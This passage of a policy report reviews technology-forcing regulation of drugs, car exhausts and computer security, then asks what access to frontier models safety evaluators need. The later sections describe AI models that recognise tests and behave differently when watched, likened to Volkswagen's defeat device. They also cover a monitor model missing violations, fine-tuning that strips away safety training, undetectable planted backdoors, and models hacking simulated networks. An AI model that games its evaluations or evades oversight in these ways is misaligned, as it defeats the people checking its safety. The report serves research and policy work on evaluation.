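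That chance depends partly on the rest of the industry. A government can punish one company for missing a requirement but can hardly close every company, so companies are safer from punishment if they all miss it. If a rival or supplier finds a way to meet the requirement, the threat of punishment becomes believable for the others.

Compliance also has to be measurable, preferably with a test that companies can run themselves long before the deadline. Without such a test, engineers can't tell whether their research is making progress, and the regulator will have trouble defending a fine in court.

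### Drugs and the controlled trial

From 1938, American manufacturers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on drug prices and on the weak evidence behind manufacturers' claims, but his proposals made little progress until the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. It never reached the American market because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept pushing for more data, according to Global Health NOW.

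Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously in October 1962. The amendments required manufacturers to provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug was effective. The FDA also had to approve each new drug before anyone could sell it. The penalty for not producing the studies was unusually credible, because the FDA could keep a drug off the market without having to fine the company or close a factory.

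The method already existed. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic, in patients with tuberculosis. The researchers randomly assigned patients to either streptomycin and bed rest or bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 given only bed rest. Random assignment prevented doctors from steering healthier patients towards the drug, so the drug was by far the most likely explanation for the difference. Many later trials also kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the real drug, so that their hopes would not affect the results.

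Few American drug studies met this standard in 1962. In an FDA history of drug regulation, the agency's Robert Temple recalls that experts at Kefauver's hearings had to explain how a well-controlled study differed from "the typical drug study", and he calls the new requirement "revolutionary". The amendments spread a method that a minority of researchers already used, which is a milder form of technology forcing than requiring an invention. The number of clinical trials then rose steeply.

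Congress had not specified what made a study adequate, and the FDA did not define this in detail until 1970. Its rules required studies to use a control group and to assign patients and judge results in ways that reduced bias.

The amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. In 1966 the agency commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to review these drugs, which it did mostly by assessing existing evidence. By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products. The FDA had judged 2,225 effective and 1,051, or about 30%, ineffective, and had not decided on the rest. Some manufacturers resisted, including Upjohn, which argued in court that doctors' wide use of its combination antibiotic Panalba was evidence that the drug worked. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1970.

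The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known criticism of the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He found that manufacturers introduced an average of more than 40 drugs a year with active ingredients new to the American market from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market. From this relationship he projected roughly as many new drugs after 1962 as before, so he attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

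He also tried to measure what patients had gained. If many drugs before 1962 had been useless, he reasoned, doctors would have learned this and stopped prescribing them. He saw little sign that doctors had abandoned drugs more often before the law than after it. He concluded that the law had kept many useful drugs and few useless ones off the market, at a net cost to patients similar to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

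Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that thalidomide would have made companies more cautious under any law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the US with Britain, which had no such efficacy requirement in the 1960s, and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. If Britain is a fair comparison, the American rules roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, but other factors raised it at least as much. Defenders of the law also argued that most of the missing drugs would have been minor variations on existing ones.

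Peltzman's estimate of the benefits looks weak given the FDA's review. Many patients recover regardless of what they take, so a doctor can prescribe a useless drug for years without noticing, and doctors had evidently done so with hundreds of products. His count of new drugs is harder to dismiss. Requiring better evidence makes every product more expensive to develop, so some worthwhile products will never appear.

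### Car exhausts and the catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to invent new ways to cut emissions. According to *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), a ruling by the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, 1975 model-year cars had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by a similar proportion a year later. Congress based these figures on how clean city air needed to be, without knowing whether carmakers could achieve them. Violators faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost.

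The EPA could measure compliance from the beginning. A technician drove the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of stops and speeds, based on a Los Angeles commute, while instruments collected and analysed the exhaust. The test measured each pollutant in grams per mile. Carmakers could run the same test in their own laboratories on any engine or device.

They still objected strongly. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a page on an advocacy site, quotes a General Motors vice president who told Congress in 1972 that having to fit catalytic converters to all the company's 1975 models could conceivably lead to a "complete stoppage" of production.

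The act allowed the EPA's administrator to suspend the standards for a year if effective technology was not available and the companies had tried in good faith to meet them. Volvo applied first, on 13 March 1972, according to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), and the American companies soon followed. The administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused. The appeals court then told him to reconsider, partly because it thought wrongly refusing a delay would do more damage than wrongly granting one.

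In April 1973 Ruckelshaus gave the industry an extra year but set interim standards, with stricter limits in California. Time described the decision as a compromise. It kept most of the pressure on carmakers, because they needed catalytic converters on their Californian cars in 1975 and chose to fit them to most of the others. Congress granted further delays in 1974 and 1977, and the EPA granted one in 1975.

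| Pollutant | Limit under the 1970 act (grams per mile) | Original model year | Model year in which the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994, after a limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

In *Engineering the Environment*, Lee (2013) traces a shift among EPA engineers and officials over the same years away from strict health-based standards.

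The catalytic converter was a known idea by 1970, but nobody had made one that would last in an ordinary car. In a converter, exhaust gas flows over a surface coated with platinum or similar metals, which helps carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead, which oil companies added to petrol, ruined the coating. According to Resilience, Engelhard, a precious metals company, found that converters could survive on unleaded petrol. The EPA ordered filling stations to stock unleaded petrol in time for the 1975 models, which no carmaker could have arranged by itself.

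Engelhard and the glassmaker Corning had a commercial reason to prove the carmakers wrong, since they would sell the parts for catalytic converters. Honda had a reason too, and its CVCC engine met the original 1975 limits in EPA tests without a converter. This competition was especially important because the US Justice Department had accused the big American carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to delay pollution controls, in a case they settled.

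Nitrogen oxides needed the opposite chemistry. A catalyst has to remove their oxygen, leaving ordinary nitrogen. A three-way catalyst treats all three pollutants at once, partly by letting carbon monoxide take the oxygen from nitrogen oxides:

2NO + 2CO → N₂ + 2CO₂

This works well only if the engine burns about 14.7 kilograms of air with each kilogram of petrol. Slightly more air leaves too much nitrogen oxide in the exhaust, and slightly less leaves too much carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel.

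Ordinary carburettors could not keep the mixture that steady, so engineers put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust pipe. The sensor produces about 0.1 volts when the exhaust contains spare oxygen and about 0.9 volts when it contains almost none. An electronic controller reads the voltage and continually adjusts the fuel. Volvo, which had been the first company to ask for more time, sold cars with this system in California from the 1977 model year. These cars met all three limits Congress had set in 1970. By 1981 most new American cars had three-way catalysts.

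Carmakers probably would not have done this so soon without the law, since drivers gain almost nothing from cleaning up their own exhaust. Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) reports that emission-control patents surged each time the rules were tightened. The disputes over delay were also useful, because the EPA had to investigate the technology to decide whether the carmakers were right about what was possible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* examines how the EPA's hearings and assessments produced knowledge for suppliers and consumer advocates as well as for the agency.

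Gerard and Lave contrast exhaust rules with another attempt to force technology on the same companies. In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring airbags in cars. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the department could require technology that was not yet ready, but it blocked the rule because the specification for the crash-test dummy was so vague that two laboratories could follow it and get different results. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s, although political opposition caused much of that delay.

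A measurable target can still be too hard to meet. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars that large manufacturers sold there in 1998 produce no exhaust. Compliance was easy to check, but batteries did not improve quickly enough, and the state dropped the requirement in 1996.

### Computer security and the Orange Book

In the 1960s, computers began to serve several people at once, and the US military wanted to keep secrets on machines that people without the necessary clearance could also use. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes how every team that tried to break into the existing systems succeeded. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer, thought repairing each hole after an attack was hopeless, and that even if a system survived, the attackers might not have been good enough. He wanted mathematical proof that nobody could get in.

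Proving that a system is secure requires a definition of security. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a non-profit research contractor, developed one with two main rules. Users may not read anything above their clearance. A program that can read secret files may not write to less secret ones, which stops a seemingly useful program from quietly copying secrets where anyone can read them. If a system starts in a secure state and every later change follows the rules, it remains secure. Designers hoped to enforce these rules with a small piece of software, called a security kernel, and prove that it worked.

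The Defense Department at first paid contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s it decided to write criteria for commercial products instead, and in 1981 it set up a centre within the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, to evaluate those products. The centre published the criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and reissued them as a military standard in 1985.

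The table below combines a summary of the levels in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) with figures from Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). The figures include repeat evaluations of new versions of the same product.

| Level | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher level | Not listed |
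| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, with records of security-related actions | 32 |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of security, and attention to hidden ways of leaking data | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with formal verification of the design | 4 |

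To reach A1, a company had to describe its design in mathematical language and use an approved software tool to show that the design followed the security model. It did not have to prove that the program matched the design. Drafts of the Orange Book included a higher level, A2, that would have required this proof, but the final version left A2 as a future possibility.

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had created one of the leading theorem-proving programs, called the A1 approach a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann of SRI International, a research institute, replied that proving a program correct was pointless if its design was wrong, and that commercial software changed too quickly for complete proofs. His position was reasonable given the tools of the time. On one early project, trained specialists verified perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and fewer than 200 people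 had the necessary skills. At that rate, one person would need 33 to 100 years to verify a 50,000-line program.

The centre approved three sets of verification tools: Gypsy from the University of Texas, the Hierarchical Development Methodology from SRI, and the Formal Development Methodology from the System Development Corporation. Engineers used these tools to write a precise description of a system and the properties it should have. The tools then helped to prove that the description had those properties, with a good deal of human guidance. Government money had supported their development since the 1970s, and the A1 requirement gave companies a reason to use them.

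Official approval also hindered the tools' development and use. Their makers had to convert them to run on the centre's type of computer just as other users were moving to desktop machines. Export controls then restricted who could use the tools. Stephen Walker, who had led the Pentagon's computer security programme, complained to the NSA that its staff were killing technologies they should have been promoting.

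Some companies got better at verification. At first, the System Development Corporation had mathematicians write the formal description while programmers worked separately. The programmers finished first and departed from the design. For Blacker, a set of devices to protect a military network, the company trained each group in the other's methods and had the mathematicians check the programmers' work. Blacker earned an A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

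Digital Equipment Corporation came close with a security kernel that ran several operating systems on one VAX computer and kept them apart. Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984. The developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network. Paul Karger, Mary Ellen Zurko and others who worked on the kernel wrote in a 1991 retrospective that it was capable of receiving an A1 rating and had done well in trials with outside users.

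Those trials did not begin in earnest until late 1989. By then the VAX model the kernel was designed for was slower and more expensive than Digital's newer ones, many customers had moved to individual workstations, and the kernel did not support Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers. Export controls would have prevented many sales, even to America's allies. Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

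Steven Lipner, the manager responsible for the cancellation, said that the market was too small to make the product profitable. He had an interest in defending that decision, but Honeywell's experience supports him. Honeywell made SCOMP, the first A1 system, and sold fewer than 30 of the original version. When it considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, and the company aimed for B3.

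Slow evaluation made the market worse. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* reports that by 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year. A staff member told the investigators, "We don't speed things up." Companies took three to six years to develop a product, and a rating often arrived after they had replaced it.

Evaluators and companies also disagreed about what the criteria meant. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted detailed design documents even for C2 products, although the Orange Book required little documentation at that level. Companies hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use. In an online forum, one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security."

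Government departments, the intended customers, often bought unrated products anyway. The National Academies' committee looked at 30 government purchasing documents from 1989 and found that five had no security requirements. A 1987 directive had more effect. It required federal agencies to use C2-rated products by 1992 for sensitive information on shared computers, and most large manufacturers obtained the rating. But some products already had the features C2 required, and Lipner regards it as an open question whether companies would have added them without the programme.

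The official definition of security also had problems. A Navy experiment found that an email system built on the Bell–LaPadula rules was almost unusable. In 1985 John McLean, a Navy researcher, described an imaginary computer that responded to any request by reclassifying everything at the lowest level of secrecy. By his account, it satisfied Bell and LaPadula's theorem but protected nothing. Other specialists disputed whether this refuted the model. Lipner judges the Orange Book negatively overall, and he adds that products evaluated under its international successor resisted attacks no better than others.

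Formal verification eventually achieved the aim of A2. In 2009, researchers at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian institute, proved that the code of a small kernel called seL4, about 8,700 lines long, matched its specification. They did this without a certification deadline, 19 years after Digital gave up.

### Could regulators measure the result first?

Congress could set an emissions target for cars before anyone knew how to meet it, because instruments could already measure exhaust. A company could try Honda's engine, a catalytic converter or anything else, and the test would show which worked. For drugs, the controlled trial was itself the way to measure the target, and the law could require trials because researchers had already shown that they worked.

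Because nobody could measure how secure a computer was, the Orange Book specified how engineers should design and document a system, and evaluators had to judge whether they had done so. A company that improved security in a different way got no credit for it. The National Research Council also criticised the process for not rewarding capabilities beyond its literal requirements.

The outcomes differed partly because of measurement and partly because the agencies had different legal powers. The FDA could keep a drug off the market, and the EPA could do the same with cars, but any company could sell a computer without a security rating. Digital might have cancelled its kernel even if the NSA had had a perfect security test. Still, a good test would have shortened the evaluations and given customers a clearer reason to pay for security.

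Some AI safety targets resemble the exhaust limits. In the AISI tests, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations when it monitored another model. A legislature could require developers to cut that figure to 1% within two years and let them choose the method, as long as an independent body kept the test cases secret and renewed them. The legislature could set similar targets for how well models resist known ways of getting around their safeguards.

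Alignment has no agreed measure of this kind. Researchers want to know whether a model will behave as intended in untested situations, including ones where it could misbehave unnoticed, but a test score covers only the situations in the test. If a law set a maximum rate of deceptive answers, developers might meet it by training models that recognise the test.

Volkswagen similarly equipped its diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving on ordinary roads, and the EPA announced the violation in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without its developer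 intending it, which would make the problem harder to find and to punish.

Requiring a promising method instead, such as an inspection of the model's internal workings before release, would risk repeating the Orange Book's mistake. Developers would work to satisfy the inspectors even if they learned little from the method about how the model behaved. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI avoids this by letting developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk, but companies then help set the target they have to meet.

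The 1962 drug law is probably a better model for the near future. A legislature could require developers to support specific safety claims with controlled experiments, and let a regulator define adequate evidence in more detail as the science improves. Such a law would work best for failures that are common enough to count. For rare, catastrophic failures, governments would first have to pay for research into measurement, as NASA did with the F-factor before the FAA could write a certification test for radar.

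## What kinds of access to a model does safety research need?

Any measurement of a model depends on what its developer lets the researcher see and change. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outsiders could send it text and read the replies, but the company kept the weights and code private. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers to find out what such restrictions prevented. Some researchers had given up projects, especially on behaviour that only the most capable models show. Others had results they could not explain because they knew too little about how the developer had built the model.

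Bucknall and Trager recommended structured access, an idea they took from the researcher Toby Shevlane. Under this approach, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives each project a controlled interface with the minimum access it needs. Most tests of dangerous abilities needed only the model's answers, while interpretability researchers often had to read and alter its internal numbers.

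In January 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors needed far more than developers were giving them. As far as the public knew, auditors of the leading models had only some general documentation and black-box access, which let them send inputs and read outputs.

### From the public interface to the weights

A researcher with an ordinary account can test whether a released product gives dangerous advice or refuses harmless requests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this kind of access as the minimum for an audit, partly because the results come from the system people actually use. But a product usually combines a model with filters that block some inputs and outputs, so an outsider often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

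Higher usage limits let researchers measure how often a rare fault occurs, or how much further a model gets when it can work for longer. Researchers also increasingly use AI models to do the research. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, argues that outside safety researchers will fall behind if company employees have much better models.

Some questions require a model with reduced safeguards. The developer can switch off the filters or supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers can then examine what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into a simulated, fairly secure company network in every completed run. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so testers would need a second test with them on to learn how much of this ability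 a member of the public could use.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers may show customers only a summary. The full text can help a researcher work out whether a model failed a task on purpose or because it lacked the ability. This evidence is imperfect because the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The examples must leave out the dangerous knowledge itself, or the researcher may teach the model what the test is meant to detect.

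White-box access covers a model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change to any weight or activation would affect the output. Researchers could use this access to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. They could suppress the pattern of activations that appears with that recognition and see whether the model behaves worse.

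Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can also train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than a set of conversations without pandering, though the classifier may also fail because the model stores the information in a form the classifier can't read.

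### Searching for a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 prompts, so its probability p is 0.0001. A random prompt misses it with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent, N of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For a 95% chance of seeing it, (1 − p)^N must equal 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

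N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) = −2.9957 / −0.000100005 ≈ 29,956

or about 30,000 prompts. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so N is roughly 3/p. A fault that appears once in a million prompts takes about three million. Such a fault can still matter, because a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would produce it 100 times a day.

Asking a model 30,000 short questions is affordable, since at one cent each they cost $300. Long tasks can cost far more. An attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 30,000 attempts would cost over $2.5 million.

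The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises the fault every time. If an automated checker misses 19% of faults, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's monitoring test, the rate of detected faults falls to 0.000081 and the number of prompts needed rises to about 37,000. If the model recognises tests and behaves well in all of them, the fault will not appear however many prompts the tester runs.

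Access to internals can shorten the search by showing researchers where to look. If all the faults lie in one hundredth of the prompts, the fault rate within that group is 1 in 100, and 299 prompts are enough. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning as it read the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of random text. The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated. An AI agent then used the differences, along with a limited number of queries, to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. An outsider would need the earlier version of the model to do this. The method would probably also work less well on a frontier model, whose later training covers many subjects.

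Seeing token probabilities also lets researchers test a model with fewer queries. A model gives every possible next token a probability and then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose it should answer "no" to a question but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering "yes". A researcher who sees only the answers would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a "yes", but would need to ask only once if the probabilities were visible.

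Partial access may not be enough for some safety research. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) presents a method for diagnosing safety failures from the scores a model gives to words associated with refusing or complying. When the researchers simulated a typical commercial interface, which reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, just 2–3% of the refusal words appeared, so the method didn't work without deeper access.

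Gradients help when the researcher knows what bad output to look for but not which prompt produces it. They indicate which changes to the prompt would make that output more likely, so a program can try the promising changes first. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to think of. Researchers can also alter the model's activations directly to cause the bad output, though there may be no prompt a user could type that produces those activations.

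Fine-tuning shortens the search by making the fault more common. If brief retraining raises its rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, then 29 prompts give a 95% chance of seeing it. Fine-tuning can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but the retrained model's failure rate is weak evidence of the original's. The researcher still has to sample the original model on realistic prompts to learn how often a fault occurs in ordinary use.

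Some faults may be undetectable whatever access researchers have. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three other computer scientists proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor (a hidden fault triggered by a secret input) that nobody with black-box access can feasibly find. In some simple kinds of model, even people who have the weights can't feasibly find it. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such backdoors, but the proof means that failing to find a fault, even with full access, doesn't guarantee that a model is sound.

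### Information, time and staff

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a model. Researchers can use training data to check whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer. They can also check whether the developer removed dangerous biology from the data or only trained the model not to discuss it.

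Access to internal test results lets an outsider check whether a developer has published a fair selection of its findings. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such a statement is better than nothing and takes the developer very little effort, but METR could not verify it without seeing the results.

Fine-tuning a large model requires settings that engineers may have spent weeks or months working out. A developer can save outside researchers much of that work by sharing its code or lending them an engineer for a few days. The researchers can then check whether a weak result is due to the model or to their own unfamiliarity with it.

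Testers also need time. When a model fails a long task, the cause may be a broken tool or a badly worded instruction, which the tester has to fix before running the task again. AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which is enough time to run existing tests but seldom enough to design new ones.

### The access levels proposed in January 2026

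Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify exactly what that means. Charnock, Tlaie, Casper and colleagues (2026) tried to make the term more concrete in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They drew on developers' published evaluation reports, existing standards, and research on open-weight models.

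They divide access into model access, information and time. Model access ranges from no access before release, through black-box and grey-box access, to white-box access. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities. They also count basic fine-tuning as grey-box, whereas the 2024 paper counted it as white-box.

Access to information covers training data, the setup in which the model will run, internal evaluations and safety measures. A developer can disclose each at a minimal, substantial or comprehensive level. For internal evaluations, minimal disclosure consists of assertions about the results. Substantial disclosure adds the methods and sample sizes, and comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts.

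Charnock and colleagues then combine these elements into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Answers and written reasoning; versions from during training, without refusal training, or with filters off | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, responses of the filters | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, full access to the filters |
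| Information | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, how well the filters perform, assertions about internal tests | Configuration of the model's tools, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, the thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
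| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |
| Matching standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation and is partly inferred. For example, the code requires access to a model's reasoning and its least-protected versions for monitoring after release. They conclude that evaluators probably need the same access before release, since the security risks are similar. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently, and that a developer could follow "best practice" and still fall short of the code.

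The term "best practice" overstates what developers were doing. AL1 requires at least 20 business days of access, a minimum taken from the code itself, but the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a quarter of that. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given more than 20 days. They relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had better access than the paper suggests.

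Access has improved in other respects since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of the design and known weaknesses. Some outside testers have read models' full reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also mentions that METR and Apollo Research had deeper access in pilot projects. It adds that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often only black-box. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

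Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether interpretability would ever be reliable enough to use in safety evaluations. Interpretability remains immature, but the case for trying it is stronger now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

Charnock and colleagues say developers could clearly provide AL2 today, and this seems right, because companies have offered most of its model access at some point. The labels may be less useful as shorthand, because the paper also allows developers to mix levels. A company could offer fine-tuning but almost no information, or give testers hundreds of pages and three days to read them. A published evaluation should therefore list what the testers received, as well as any access level.

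### What developers stand to lose

Developers worry most that someone will steal the weights. A thief could run the model without paying to train it and could remove its safeguards. But researchers can do white-box research without being given a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which researchers send their code to the developer's servers, which run it on the model and return the results. In one version, the researchers first write and debug the code on a mock model they can freely inspect.

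The results can still leak information about the model. For example, a model might use 8,000 numbers in its last layer to calculate scores for 100,000 possible tokens. Across prompts, the lists of scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways, so someone who collects enough lists can work out the size of the layer. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2024 to extract architectural details from commercial models. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what leaves their servers. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer thinks a request goes too far.

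Researchers who need more freedom could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that can hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer. Charnock and colleagues report that these privacy tools are still inefficient for very large computations, and that enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time.

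*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how each kind of access affects the risk of theft as an unanswered question. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) began to answer it in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. With support from Google, they consulted 39 experts and rated six types of access against seven security risks. Several of the risks are fairly mundane, such as stolen passwords, accidental disclosure, and accounts that still work after an evaluation has finished. Temporary accounts and a record of who opened which file would address much of this. The severity ratings are the experts' judgements, so they are more useful for choosing precautions than for estimating how likely a leak is.

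Trade secrets are harder to protect by technical means, because an evaluator who works for several developers can't forget what they learned at one when they visit the next. Financial auditors handle the same problem with confidentiality agreements, training and rules on conflicts of interest, and AI developers could adopt all of these. Casper and colleagues also point out that developers regularly recruit one another's staff, who may carry more secrets than an auditor would. Confidentiality also makes results harder to check, so the contract should settle, before testing begins, what the evaluator can publish.

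One objection to giving outside evaluators access is that it takes staff time. Engineers have to build the interface, supervise its use and answer questions, often in the busy weeks before a release. Standard terms and a single contact person would reduce this work but not eliminate it. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, already sets some minimum conditions, so each evaluator doesn't have to negotiate them from scratch. But giving evaluators 20 business days may delay a release, and if the developer keeps changing the model during that time, the evaluators may test a different version from the one the public gets.

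Developers also have an interest in exaggerating these difficulties. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The security risks justify giving deep access to fewer people under stricter controls, but are a weak reason to withhold token probabilities or a few extra weeks of access from an evaluator the developer already trusts.

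### Can researchers use open-weight models instead?

Researchers avoid most of these negotiations when they use open-weight models. Anyone can download one, read its activations and retrain it, and the developer can't withdraw it halfway through a study. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open weights for some of its work.

How well open-weight models can stand in for closed ones depends partly on how far behind they are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI warned against applying the estimate to abilities other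 than hacking.

AISI reported in December that the gap has broadly held (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated attacks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different index, from the research group Epoch AI, and found a slightly longer lag of six to seven months. For general ability, the lag is often shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that several leading open models were roughly two to six months behind when their weights came out, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

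An average lag can hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported a test in which models tried to turn software flaws into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the most severe kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, in an average of 20 out of 41 attempts. Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, achieved it in none, so a researcher could not have used it to study how models behave when they can carry out such attacks. All these estimates also compare open models with publicly available closed ones, and developers often have stronger models in-house.

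Open models work well for developing methods. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, reports experiments on six of them, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers can plant a fault in such a model and test whether their method finds it, which would be hard to do with a company's flagship product. Larger open models are harder to run. One with a trillion parameters needs about two terabytes of memory at the usual precision, more than most university groups have on suitable chips. Open models also seldom come with their training data, although OLMo 3, one of the six in that study, does.

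Researchers can't establish whether a particular closed model has a fault by studying an open one. Two models with the same hacking score may have been trained quite differently, and one may deceive its users in situations where the other doesn't. Some weaknesses do carry over, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models. But when an attack fails to carry over, the closed model may still have the same weakness, which a different prompt would expose.

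The most practical arrangement is probably for researchers to develop a method on an open model and then have the closed model's developer run the code on its own servers. The developer would need to cooperate for days instead of months and would not have to share the weights. Code written for one model's internals may need substantial changes to work on another's, so the developer would still have to share some details of the architecture or lend an engineer who knows it.

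## How do government institutes get to test unreleased models?

The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, get to test unreleased models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can demand access by law.

### What the agreements provide

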